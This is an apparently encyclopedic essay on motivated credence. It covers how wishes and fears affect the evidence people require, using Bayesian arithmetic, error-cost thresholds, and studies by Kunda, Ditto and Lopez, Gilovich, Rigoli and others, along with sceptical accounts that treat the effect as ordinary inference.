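# Motivated credence: how wishes and needs change the evidence we ask for

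## What it means to need less evidence for a welcome claim

Motivated credence is confidence or belief that is stronger than the evidence alone would make it, because the person wants the claim to be true or would gain from believing it. Psychologists study how this happens, and philosophers argue over whether it is always a fault. Both need terms for how much evidence a person has, how much that person asks for, and where a wish has an effect. Most of these terms come from probability theory.

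Anna and Ruth each take a home pregnancy test and see the same very faint line, which can mean pregnancy or only that the strip has dried. Anna has hoped for a child for a year, and she rings her sister to say she is pregnant. Ruth, who dreads a pregnancy, decides the result is inconclusive and buys another test.

### Credence, belief and the weight of evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each woman had a credence of 0.1 before the test that she was pregnant, or odds of 1 to 9 in favor. Outright belief, unlike credence, means taking the claim to be true, as Anna does when she picks up the phone. The evidential threshold is the credence at which a person stops leaving the question open and believes an answer.

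How far the faint line should move either woman depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 60 per cent of pregnant women would see such a line at this stage, and 20 per cent of women who are not pregnant, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

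The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Here the posterior odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or 1 to 3, so the new credence is 0.25 for both women. Their hopes are not part of the calculation.

The prior matters more than people tend to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a case in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5 per cent of unconnected people would match by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 20, so if the prior credence that the blood is the defendant's was 0.01, the match raises it to about 0.17, well below the 0.95 that the coincidence rate might seem to imply.

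This complicates the everyday evidence for wishful belief. Patients seek a second opinion more often after bad news than after good, but this need not reflect a double standard. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that a dire diagnosis is often also a rare one. Even a patient with no wishes about the result would want more evidence for it. The comparison between Anna and Ruth avoids this problem only because they start from the same prior.

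### How the costs of error set a threshold

Bayes' rule takes both women to 0.25 and leaves open whether 0.25 is enough to believe on. One way to answer is to ask what each possible mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of believing the claim when it is false, and M the cost of missing it when it is true. At a credence of c, believing has an expected cost of (1 − c) × F, and not believing has an expected cost of c × M. The two are equal when c reaches

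t = F / (F + M)

and above that point believing is the cheaper risk.

If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the claim then needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to bring the odds to even. Suppose Anna is taking a medicine that could harm an early pregnancy, and missing the truth would be three times as bad for her as a false belief. Then t falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and a ratio of 3 is enough, so the faint line is sufficient evidence. In general, the ratio a person needs is F/M divided by the prior odds.

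The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold by treating a belief as a bet that wins if the claim is true and loses if it is false. He credits Kenny Easwaran with the earlier proof. If a false belief loses twice what a true one gains, the threshold is 2/3. Dorst counts only gains and losses in accuracy, weighted by how much a question matters to the inquiry, whereas harm from a medicine is a practical loss. The algebra is the same for both, but whether practical losses *ought* to be included is disputed.

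A threshold as low as 0.25 also looks odd because it could let Anna believe both that she is pregnant and that she is not. If her credence that she is pregnant is 0.25, her credence that she is not is 0.75, which is above a threshold of 0.5 for "not pregnant". Dorst rules this out by requiring that, whether the claim is true or false, a wrong answer loses more than a right answer gains. If the threshold for a claim is t, the threshold for its denial must then be above 1 − t, so Anna's threshold for "not pregnant" must be above 0.75. Thresholds can also be below one half when nobody has a stake. In one of Dorst's examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to answer "I think Steve will", at a credence of 0.48.

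Some philosophers don't accept that believing something means having a credence in it above a threshold. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain of losing, but many hold that this person should believe only that losing is *likely*. Dorst replies that people outside philosophy readily say "I think it will lose". The threshold can serve here as a simplification, and Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, compares it to a point-mass in physics.

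Lynch argues against a psychological theory on which people set their evidence thresholds by how much harm they expect from being wrong. The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates the theory with Gordon, a CIA officer suspected of being a double agent. Gordon's parents and colleagues have roughly the same evidence, and both groups want him to be innocent. Wrongly believing him guilty could wreck his parents' relationship with him, while wrongly believing him innocent could be dangerous for his colleagues. On this theory, the parents should therefore need less evidence to believe him innocent, and the colleagues should need less to believe him guilty, even though they want him to be innocent.

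Lynch raises two difficulties that bear on what a wish can do here. Gordon's parents would be distressed to believe him guilty whether or not he was, so their distress is not a harm of error, though Mele counts it among the harms of wrongly believing him guilty. Anna's joy at believing she is pregnant likewise doesn't depend on whether she is, so it belongs in neither F nor M. Her hope might even raise the threshold, since wrongly believing she was pregnant would hurt her badly. A wish lowers the threshold only if it makes missing the truth worse or a false belief less harmful, as Anna's wish to protect a pregnancy does.

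Lynch's other objection is that the theory may not describe belief. A builder unsure of his costs may assume, for planning purposes, that every subcontractor will charge the top of the range, but he will reason differently if he is offered a bet on the actual total. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means adopting a claim as a basis for action without necessarily believing it. Lynch argues that the colleagues' caution about Gordon is probably of this kind. The argument has some force, because the most familiar uses of error-cost thresholds concern decisions. Doctors weigh the harm of treating a healthy patient against the benefit of treating a sick one, and some legal theorists would ask for stronger proof of murder than of petty theft. If Lynch is right, Anna might stop taking the medicine at 0.25 and still have no view on whether she is pregnant.

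### Two routes to the same belief

Anna could also end up believing with her threshold still at 0.5, if her wish changed how the line looks to her, so that evidence with a ratio of 3 seemed to have a ratio of 9. Her odds would then rise from 1:9 to even, and her credence to 0.5.

| | Weight given to the line | Credence afterwards | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the wish | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Question stays open |
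| Lower threshold | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Believes |
| Inflated evidence | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Believes |

Anna's sister could not tell the last two rows apart over the phone, but a bet would separate them. With the lower threshold, Anna still thinks the odds are 3 to 1 against her being pregnant and would turn down an even bet that she is. With the inflated evidence, she would wrongly think an even bet fair. Inflating the evidence distorts her credence, while lowering the threshold leaves it as good as Ruth's, so any complaint against her in that case has to be about what she does with it.

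### Where a wish can enter

Threshold and weight are two of at least six places where wanting a claim to be true can make a difference:

- Anna's prior may be too high before she opens the packet.
- She may search selectively, reading only the stories of women whose faint lines turned out to be pregnancies.
- She may stop at the first welcome result, where an unwelcome one would have sent her out for another test.
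- She may give the line more weight than it deserves.
- She may forget the faint line two months ago that came to nothing.
- She may settle for a lower credence before she believes.

Research on how people seek, remember and weigh evidence is uneven. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), reports that people remember congenial information better, but that the overall effect is small and varies a good deal between studies. People also prefer to seek out congenial information, again with wide variation. Both findings are hard to interpret, because a person may seek out or remember hostile evidence in order to rebut it. The clearest and most studied case is how people weigh evidence they already have.

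Gesiarz and colleagues tried to distinguish several of the entry points. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or mostly telephones. Each participant had "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points for being in it and lost points for being in the other, whatever they judged. Accuracy earned a separate reward, so participants had nothing to gain from a biased answer. They still viewed fewer items before settling on the welcome factory than before settling on the unwelcome one, and a smaller share of those items supported their choice. They mistook 31 per cent of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, and made the opposite mistake in 25 per cent of cases.

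The researchers then fitted a model in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. In the best-fitting version, the starting point was slightly nearer the welcome answer (0.512, where 0.5 is neutral), and evidence built up faster when the participant was in the welcome factory. Gesiarz and colleagues read the starting point as a leaning that people bring with them, much like a prior. But a lower threshold for the welcome answer would fit equally well, because moving the starting point towards one boundary produces the same choices as moving both boundaries the same distance the other way. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, tripling the prior odds has the same effect on how much evidence a person needs as cutting the threshold odds to a third. The faster build-up, which appeared in the estimates for 87 per cent of participants, is harder to explain by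 a lower threshold. It suggests that participants gave the evidence a different weight, which is the kind of influence that distorts credence.

Anxiety can also change how much evidence people need. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, ran the same factory game after telling some participants that they would later have to give a speech to a panel of judges. These participants needed weaker evidence than a calm control group to conclude that they were in the unwelcome factory, although the speech had nothing to do with factories. So even though Ruth dreads a pregnancy, enough anxiety could make her the easier of the two to convince.

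### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and wishful thinking

Motivated reasoning, in the usual sense, means searching for, weighing or recalling evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to reach a particular conclusion, now usually called a directional motive, from the wish to be accurate.

Confirmation bias is favouring what one *already believes*, and it can occur without any wish for the belief to be true. In the experiment reported in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people judged which way a display was moving and then saw more evidence. When they had been confident in their first judgement, they took in evidence for it more readily than evidence against it. They had no obvious reason to hope for one direction over the other.

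Outside the laboratory, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are difficult to separate because people's beliefs usually match their wishes. In a pessimist, however, the two can have opposite effects. Suppose that a woman longs for a child but, after years of disappointment, is sure she will never have one. If she saw a faint line on a pregnancy test, confirmation bias would lead her to dismiss it, while motivated reasoning would lead her to seize on it.

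Wishful thinking is a looser term. Some psychologists use it for the biased weighing of evidence, but in ordinary speech it suggests moving from "I want this" to "this is so" with little reasoning in between. Motivated reasoners do reason, and Hutmacher and colleagues describe them as keeping up an illusion of objectivity by looking for justifications that could pass as rational, which limits what they can bring themselves to believe.

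### Evidence for a claim and benefits of believing it

The faint line on Anna's pregnancy test is evidence that she is pregnant. Believing that she is pregnant would give her a happy week, which may be another kind of reason to believe it but is not evidence about her body.

*The Ethics of Belief* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which the evidence favors one belief and practical interests favor another. A parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and the daughter explains that she has taken up meditation and has been burning incense. The smell is moderate evidence of drugs, but the relationship will suffer if the parent comes to see her as a drug user. The parent therefore has something to gain from believing her explanation, though that gain doesn't make it any more probable.

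It can be hard to separate the benefit of a belief from the evidence for it. A cancer patient may have read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so. If that is true, the patient's confidence is beneficial and perhaps also evidence that they will survive, since it raises their chance of surviving. In the parent's case there is no such link, so the benefit is a reason to believe only if a benefit can be a reason without also being evidence.

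This raises two questions. The first is whether people require less evidence for welcome claims, after accounting for differences in what they already believed, and if so, by which of the six routes. Experiments can help answer that. The second is whether it can ever be right to require less, as William James held in the 1890s when he defended believing in line with our needs. Finding that everyone does it would not settle the second question.

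## The view that wishes change the standard of proof

The idea that strong feeling lowers the demand for evidence predates the experiments on it. William James held in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that people need hardly any evidence to believe an idea that excites them enough.

He uses "belief" for every degree of assurance, so the word covers both credence and outright belief. He thinks belief is a feeling, close to the emotions, and that its true opposite is doubt. On his account, people take anything they think of to be real unless it clashes with something else they take to be real. A newborn that had only ever seen a candle could not doubt that the candle was real, even if it were a hallucination. Strong feeling prevents doubt by suppressing the competing thoughts that doubt requires.

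James names "blame, dread, and hope" as the great passions behind belief, and attributes their force to the bodily commotion they cause: "Nothing which I can feel like that can be false." A man who laughs at ghosts by day may believe in them when he is alone at midnight and hears a strange noise. To people who walk along a kerb quite sure they won't fall, a fall seems imminent at the edge of a precipice because the thought of it sickens them. When someone they love is ill, people send for whatever remedy a neighbour suggests, and for a day at least they believe the danger has passed. James calls the ability to suspend belief when faced with an exciting idea the highest result of education.

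Dread is on that list, so this theory is more about excitement than about wishing. It implies that Ruth's fear of pregnancy could lead her to belief as quickly as Anna's hope. This fits well with the experiment by Globig and colleagues, in which anxious people needed weaker evidence to reach an unwelcome conclusion. But James supports the theory with anecdotes, many of them about moments of terror, grief or mob violence. He gives feeling a smaller role in calmer questions. There he expects people to use evidence first to narrow down the theories. If several explain their observations about equally well, he expects them to adopt the one that appeals most to their emotional and practical needs. This is closer to what later psychologists proposed.

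### Finding reasons for a welcome conclusion

By the 1970s critics had a general reply to studies of self-serving belief: people might draw flattering conclusions simply because these seemed plausible, given what they already believed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) thought the dispute had dragged on partly because few researchers had asked how a wish could produce a belief.

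Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. In Kunda's theory, she can't just decide to believe it, because she also wants to be rational. She searches her memory for evidence that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The wish biases her search, so her past successes come to mind more readily than her failures. She may then use what she remembers to build a theory about why her kind of personality suits academic work. She accepts the conclusion if the resulting case looks good enough, and otherwise gives it up. She feels objective because she doesn't realize that a different wish would have brought other memories to mind.

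Some of the evidence for this concerns memory. Sanitioso and colleagues persuaded some people that introversion helps academic success and others that extraversion does. People who had heard the case for introversion recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it sooner. Their views of themselves also shifted, but within limits. Extraverts rated themselves as less extraverted after hearing that introversion was useful, but still as much more extraverted than introverts did.

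In another experiment that Kunda describes, people saw a man get a perfect score on some history questions. Those who expected to be his partner in a quiz rated his ability at history higher than did those who expected to play against him. His future opponents also thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck played a larger part, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. They still rated him above average. A wish may have no effect when people have little relevant information to work with. People usually like someone more if they expect to date them, but men in one study who knew only trivial things about a woman, such as her tastes in food and colours, liked her no better if they expected a date than if they expected a brief meeting.

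A wish may also affect which rules of reasoning people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate the chance that it was. They know how reliable the witness is and what share of the city's taxis are green, but they usually ignore the share. When Ginossar and Trope asked people to answer as the green company's lawyer would, they used the share and gave much lower estimates if green taxis were rare. Kunda leaves open whether these "lawyers" searched for a rule that suited them or only thought harder and came across a good one.

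Her best reply to the critics is a study of her own, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same background beliefs about caffeine. Women showed the difference only when the article described the risk as serious.

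On this theory, though, the standard of proof hardly moves. The student holds her favourite conclusion to the same standard as any other, which is that a reasonable observer could accept the case for it. Her wish has already filled that case with one-sided material, so it raises her credence without changing her threshold. One finding in Kunda's review suggests otherwise. Arrowood and Ross studied people who might or might not have to take a test. Those who put a lot of effort into preparing, or expected to, rated themselves as more likely to have to take it. But effort made no difference when the question was about people in their position in general and the answer was a percentage. Kunda suggests that people read a 60 per cent chance as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely" depending on which they prefer, which would change their threshold but not their credence.

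### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich's account centres on a change of standard. He wrote in 1991 that people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. The first standard is easy to meet because almost any claim has some support, while the second is hard to meet because almost any body of evidence has a flaw. Anna needs only one faint line, while Ruth can object that dried strips show lines too.

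Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), compare the questions "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?" to the standards of proof in American civil and criminal courts, under which O. J. Simpson lost his civil trial but won his criminal one. Each standard is reasonable in its place, but motivated reasoners choose between them according to what they want to believe. Dawson and colleagues also report that people will endorse this difference openly. When asked which standard of evidence suited a question, those who wanted to reject a claim picked a version of "Must I?", and those who wanted to accept it picked a version of "Can I?"

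The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on this contrast in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints a description of two of them by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. In one, Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez had told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom a blank strip was bad news watched it much longer than those for whom it was good news.

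In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, each with a piece of information about him, and could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. The information strongly suggested that he was unintelligent. People who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, looking for something to his credit.

Ditto explains such results by the quantity of thought. People examine unwelcome information more thoroughly than welcome information, so they are more likely to find faults in the unwelcome information. It is enough that Anna stops thinking sooner than Ruth, and neither has to suppress a memory or twist an argument. The account also allows unwelcome evidence to persuade people, because thorough scrutiny of good evidence shows that it is good. In other experiments by Dawson and colleagues, people who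 were reluctant to accept a claim accepted it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid.

A long wait at the strip could have several causes, and the wait alone doesn't show which. People may have wanted a higher credence before believing they were ill, or they may have given the blank strip less weight as evidence. They may also have been fairly sure beforehand that they were healthy, and so had good reason to expect the strip to turn green. Defenders of ordinary inference raise this last objection against the whole line of research.

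### Looking for the exception

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's own experiments suggest that people with something to fear think differently, as well as for longer. They used the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test it. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. Usually only about a fifth of people get it right. Offering them money makes them more eager but seldom more successful.

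In the first study, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Nearly all of them scored clearly "high" or "low" in emotional lability. They then read about research on monks and rabbis, and considered the hypothesis that all the men with one of these temperaments had died early. Four cards, each standing for one of the men, showed "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose two to turn over.

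When the hypothesis linked their own temperament to early death, 11 of 24 students (46 per cent) chose the right pair, against 2 of 20 (10 per cent) when it concerned the other temperament. The groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Most students in both groups picked the temperament named in the hypothesis. The groups differed in whether they also checked the man who had died late, who might be an exception.

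In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes and could turn over as many cards as they thought necessary. In each session, they tested a stereotype that one of the students had supplied about a group he or she belonged to, such as "All women are bad drivers".

| Stereotype | About the student's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% correct | 16% correct |
| Positive | 14% correct | 20% correct |

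Familiarity with stereotypes about their own group probably doesn't explain why the insulted students did better, because it should have helped with the flattering stereotypes too. It is harder to rule out that they may have thought the insulting stereotype false, since earlier researchers had found that people do rather better on the task with rules they already suspect. The first study is less open to this objection, because chance determined which temperament the hypothesis was unfavorable to.

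These results are difficult to explain by amount of thought alone, since extra effort seldom solves the puzzle. They also aren't direct evidence about thresholds, because Dawson and colleagues never asked the students whether they believed the rule. They show that a wish improved the *search* for evidence. The students with something to fear looked for the exception, as everyone should have done, while the others made the usual mistake.

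### The costs of being wrong

Gilovich describes two standards but doesn't explain why anyone would have them. The error-cost theory, which Mele illustrates with Gordon, the suspected double agent, offers an explanation. The psychologists James Friedrich (1993) and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman (1996) developed this theory, which uses the same reasoning as F and M in the threshold formula. Lynch notes that people may also settle for less evidence when more is hard to get, or when the question is unimportant to them. Friedrich did not suppose that people generally make these calculations consciously.

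Mele uses the theory to explain how people deceive themselves without intending to. One mistake seems worse to a person than the other, so the person requires more evidence before risking it and less before risking the other, and comes to believe something the evidence does not support. On this explanation, the person does not have to know the truth and hide it from himself, as he would if self-deception were like deceiving somebody else.

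The same mechanism could also explain why some people deceive themselves into believing what they *don't* want to be true. A jealous husband may become sure on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful because trusting her wrongly seems the worse mistake. Mele treats how bad each mistake would be as only part of the explanation. He doesn't say, for instance, that Gordon's parents or colleagues are deceiving themselves, which would require at least that their belief be false.

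The theory does not easily explain the saliva strip results. Someone who wrongly believes he is healthy may go without treatment, whereas someone who wrongly believes he is ill has an anxious week and a second test. If people set their standard of proof by the harm each error would do, they should accept the bad news quickly, but Ditto and Lopez found them slow to accept it. Mele and Friedrich can reply that believing the bad news is distressing and that people try to avoid distress too. But as Lynch objected in Gordon's case, such distress comes with the belief whether it is true or false, so it isn't a consequence of being wrong.

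Kunda suspected that higher stakes might make people with a strong wish *more* biased, because they would put more effort into justifying the belief they wanted to hold. The theory predicts instead that people will ask for more evidence before adopting a belief if being wrong would have serious consequences. When Kunda wrote, nobody had seriously tested her suspicion.

### An unconscious wager

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) presents a mathematical model that can include both errors and feelings. It has two stages, both unconscious. In the first, a person forms credences by Bayes' rule, uninfluenced by wishes. In the second, the person considers the value of accepting each hypothesis if it is true and if it is false, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds the results. The hypothesis with the highest total, or expected value, becomes the conscious belief. The philosopher Blaise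 Pascal argued in his wager that people *should* decide whether to believe in God this way. Rigoli suggests that people already form ordinary beliefs this way without knowing it.

One of his examples has two hypotheses: that the climate is changing dramatically, and that this is a hoax. Suppose that after seeing the evidence a woman has a credence of 0.2 in climate change. Accepting it is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value is

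0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

If accepting the hoax hypothesis has an expected value of 2, she will consciously believe in climate change, even though her unconscious credence is 4 to 1 against it. In this model, her confidence is the difference between the two expected values, or 1.6. This number is not a probability, and it would rise if she had more to gain from the belief, even with no new evidence.

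Information can change a belief by providing evidence or by changing how rewarding the belief is to hold. Someone whose friend despises climate sceptics might come to accept climate change because agreeing has become more rewarding, even if she thinks the friend knows nothing about it. The head of an oil company could have the opposite incentive, since wrongly accepting climate change would mean giving up profits for nothing.

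The model also distinguishes wishing that something were true from wishing to believe it. Anna would be happy to *be* pregnant, and she would also be happy to *believe* that she is. The first happiness comes with the pregnancy, whatever she believed beforehand. It adds the same amount to the expected value of believing and of not believing, so it cancels out. This is why Rigoli's simulations show no general bias towards what people hope is true.

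The second happiness comes only with the belief. Rigoli allows for rewards of this sort, such as a bonus for sticking to an opinion because changing one's mind looks weak. If J stands for a reward that comes with believing, whether or not the claim is true, then believing becomes the better choice above

t = (F − J) / (F + M)

If each error would lower Anna's utility by 1 and the joy of believing would raise it by 0.5, her threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the faint line is enough evidence. If the joy would raise it by 1, the threshold is zero and she needs no evidence.

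Rigoli considers a person who will receive a billion dollars for believing that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States. He supposes that the value of any payoff levels off below some ceiling, which avoids the absurd prediction that the person would believe this claim. Under the formula, a ceiling is not enough unless it is lower than the loss from a false belief. Kunda's simpler explanation is that nobody could put together a respectable case for the claim.

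The same formula can explain why people were slow in the saliva strip test, if distress at the bad news counts as a negative J. But then error costs push people towards believing in the illness while distress pushes them away from it, so the model fits either result unless someone measures the two separately.

Rigoli relies on a study by Harris and colleagues about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. Participants estimated how likely the child was to pick a poisonous apple. In one version, the father could do nothing to prevent it. In the other, he would hear the participant's estimate and could decide to put up a fence. Estimates were higher in the second version. This is what we would expect if people adjust their estimates according to how much harm an error could do, because an underestimate does harm only if someone can act on it.

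Rigoli contrasts his model with one in which a wish raises the prior. That model predicts that people give higher estimates for whatever they prefer, and he considers the evidence for this effect mixed.

### Belief or playing safe

However, an estimate that a father will act on is partly a warning, and people may exaggerate a warning to be safe. Lynch finds this weakness in error-cost theories generally, which he thinks probably describe acceptance rather than belief. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while believing him guilty. A judge who believes a man committed fraud may acquit him for lack of proof and still not trust him with her savings.

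Lynch considers how the bad consequences of being wrong could influence a belief. They could be the person's reasons for it, but then the reasoning would be unintelligible. Nobody thinks, "The evidence for this is very strong, and a mistake about it would be a disaster, so it is false."

Practical considerations could instead be reasons for setting a standard, with the evidence alone deciding whether a belief meets it. A lecturer might likewise choose a pass mark for practical reasons and then grade essays on their merits. But if the lecturer grades the essays first and then chooses the pass mark, practical reasons help decide who passes. A person might similarly weigh all the evidence before fixing a threshold. Lynch thinks this person would be believing for practical reasons after all, which brings back the first difficulty.

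The expected harm from a mistake might still shift the threshold causally, without anyone reasoning from it. Lynch admits he has no argument to rule this out. He finds it less natural because people in similar cases from the philosophical literature openly discuss how a mistake would harm them, and because nobody has explained how the causal influence would work.

This last part of the argument is the least secure. People who ask "Must I?" of a claim they dislike need not offer their dislike as a reason for strictness. They can believe they are asking for the proper amount of evidence, while the dislike affects how much seems proper. If a wish can work like that, a fear of error might too. Rigoli also gives a reason why people would weigh the consequences unconsciously, which Lynch found missing from the earlier theory. A liar who believes his own lie shows fewer signs of lying, and others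 may punish him less if they discover the truth, so evolution may have favoured people who deceive themselves. This is a conjecture, but it offers an answer to Lynch's objection.

Lynch suggests an evolutionary explanation of his own, in which the individual doesn't weigh the consequences of being wrong. A cat bolts at a slight noise because its jumpy ancestors survived to breed, while more relaxed animals tended to get eaten. It doesn't compare the harm of running from a friend with the harm of trusting an enemy. Similarly, a hypochondriac may leap to the worst diagnosis because fear makes any ambiguous symptom look ominous.

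An inherited reflex explains sudden fears better than it explains the orchard estimates, which depended on whether a father could build a fence. A reflex is unlikely to be so specific. If the estimates were sincere, the participants must have been responding to the costs in some way, and if they were warnings, Lynch's objection stands.

One way to test whether people are playing safe would be to pay them for accurate estimates that nobody else would see or act on. The factory game by Gesiarz and colleagues came close to this, and participants still favoured the factory they had invested in. Playing safe can't explain that result, and neither can the cost of errors, because wrongly choosing that factory was no cheaper than wrongly choosing the other. The result more likely came from the wish itself, or from the pleasure of thinking it had come true.

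## The view that apparent wishful belief is ordinary inference

Anna and Ruth had the same credence before the test only because the example stipulated it. In practice, a woman who hopes for a pregnancy has usually been trying for one, and a woman who dreads it has usually taken precautions. If Anna's prior credence is 0.25 and Ruth's is 0.05, a faint line with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises Anna's credence to 0.5 and Ruth's to about 0.14. Anna then rings her sister and Ruth buys another test, but both have reasoned correctly from the same result.

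Sceptics about motivated reasoning think much of the evidence for it is weak because people tend to want what they already have some reason to expect. An apparent preference for welcome conclusions may therefore only be a preference for likely ones.

### Expecting to succeed

The psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross made this argument in 1975 about the familiar finding that people credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. Most people try to succeed and expect to. It is sensible to look for an unusual cause when something unexpected happens, so a student who has passed every exam but one may reasonably suspect that something was odd about that one. People who are improving also see their results rise as they work, so they are more likely to think effort matters than someone who fails however hard she tries.

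Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross extended the argument in *Human Inference* (1980), which traced many apparently self-serving errors to ordinary habits of thought. Both works show that a flattering conclusion is weak evidence that a wish influenced it until someone has checked what the person expected beforehand, though neither shows that wishes have no effect.

### Doubting a study because of its result

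The same reasoning applies to how people judge evidence. Suppose Helen has a credence of 0.9 that the death penalty deters murder, and no wish either way. She is about to read a study, and she thinks that 60 per cent of such studies are sound. To keep the arithmetic simple, a sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to report either answer. If the study reports no deterrence, her credence that it is sound should be

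(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23

If it reports deterrence, the 0.1 becomes 0.9, and the answer is about 0.73.

| | Study reports deterrence | Study reports no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's credence that the study is sound | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Helen's credence in deterrence | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Even if the two studies used identical methods, Helen has good reason to think worse of the one that surprised her, much as she would suspect a bathroom scale that showed her ten kilos lighter than yesterday. She also has reason to spend longer looking for flaws in it, since it is nearly three times as likely to be flawed. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people behaved like this. They scrutinised arguments against their prior beliefs for longer, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.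 The long waits in Ditto and Lopez's saliva strip experiment may be another example.

However, although Helen rates the two studies unequally, either result changes her odds on deterrence by the same factor of 4, raising them from 9:1 to 36:1 or lowering them to 2.25:1. If she read one study of each kind, her odds would end up back at 9:1. This simple model therefore justifies unequal scrutiny but doesn't explain why mixed evidence would make anyone's beliefs more extreme.

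A natural mistake in reasoning could explain it without any wish. Helen might first mark the unwelcome study down to 0.23 because its result was surprising, and then count her prior twice by using that low mark to decide how much the result should count. The unwelcome study would then have a ratio of only 1.6 and the welcome one a ratio of 6.4, so reading both would move her odds from 9:1 to 36:1.

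### The death penalty experiment

The best-known experiment on unequal scrutiny used this question. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one supporting the claim that it deters murder and one contradicting it. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The before-and-after study supported deterrence for half the participants and contradicted it for the other half, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

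Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. Their reported beliefs shifted as they read, and by the end both groups said they held their original views more strongly.

Helen's arithmetic predicts the unequal ratings. Lord and colleagues chose participants for their existing views, and most of those who wanted the death penalty to work also believed that it did. Swapping the methods ruled out study quality as the cause of the difference, but it didn't separate the effect of participants' wishes from that of their prior beliefs.

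The polarisation would be harder for a sceptic to explain, but later work makes it look less general. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found biased judgements of the evidence in four studies, and people again reported becoming more polarised on capital punishment, but self-reported change is weaker evidence than measured change. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a paper from 1996, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes moves people from moderate views to extreme ones, but not often. Some of the apparent polarisation was people with no opinion forming a moderate one. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and an exact replication of the 1979 study, and found no sign in the surveys that evidence against people's views hardened those views.

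People's ratings of a study can also be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In Kunda's caffeine study, the women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the article but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease it described.

Many experiments on political bias have the same flaw as the death penalty study. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two standard designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as leading to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, which also changes whether the conclusion fits what people already believed. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile party. A voter who thinks her own party is usually right has reason to trust its endorsement, whatever she would like to be true. Tappin and colleagues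 conclude that such experiments often can't show whether political motives caused the difference in people's judgements.

### When a bias is a mistake

Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that treating information unequally is not enough to make a bias a fault. Any method of estimation is sometimes wrong, so the error must appear on average, across a wide range of circumstances. It must also do some harm, primarily to accuracy. They think much social psychology doesn't meet the first requirement, because observing people treat a few pieces of information unevenly can't show the average effect of that habit.

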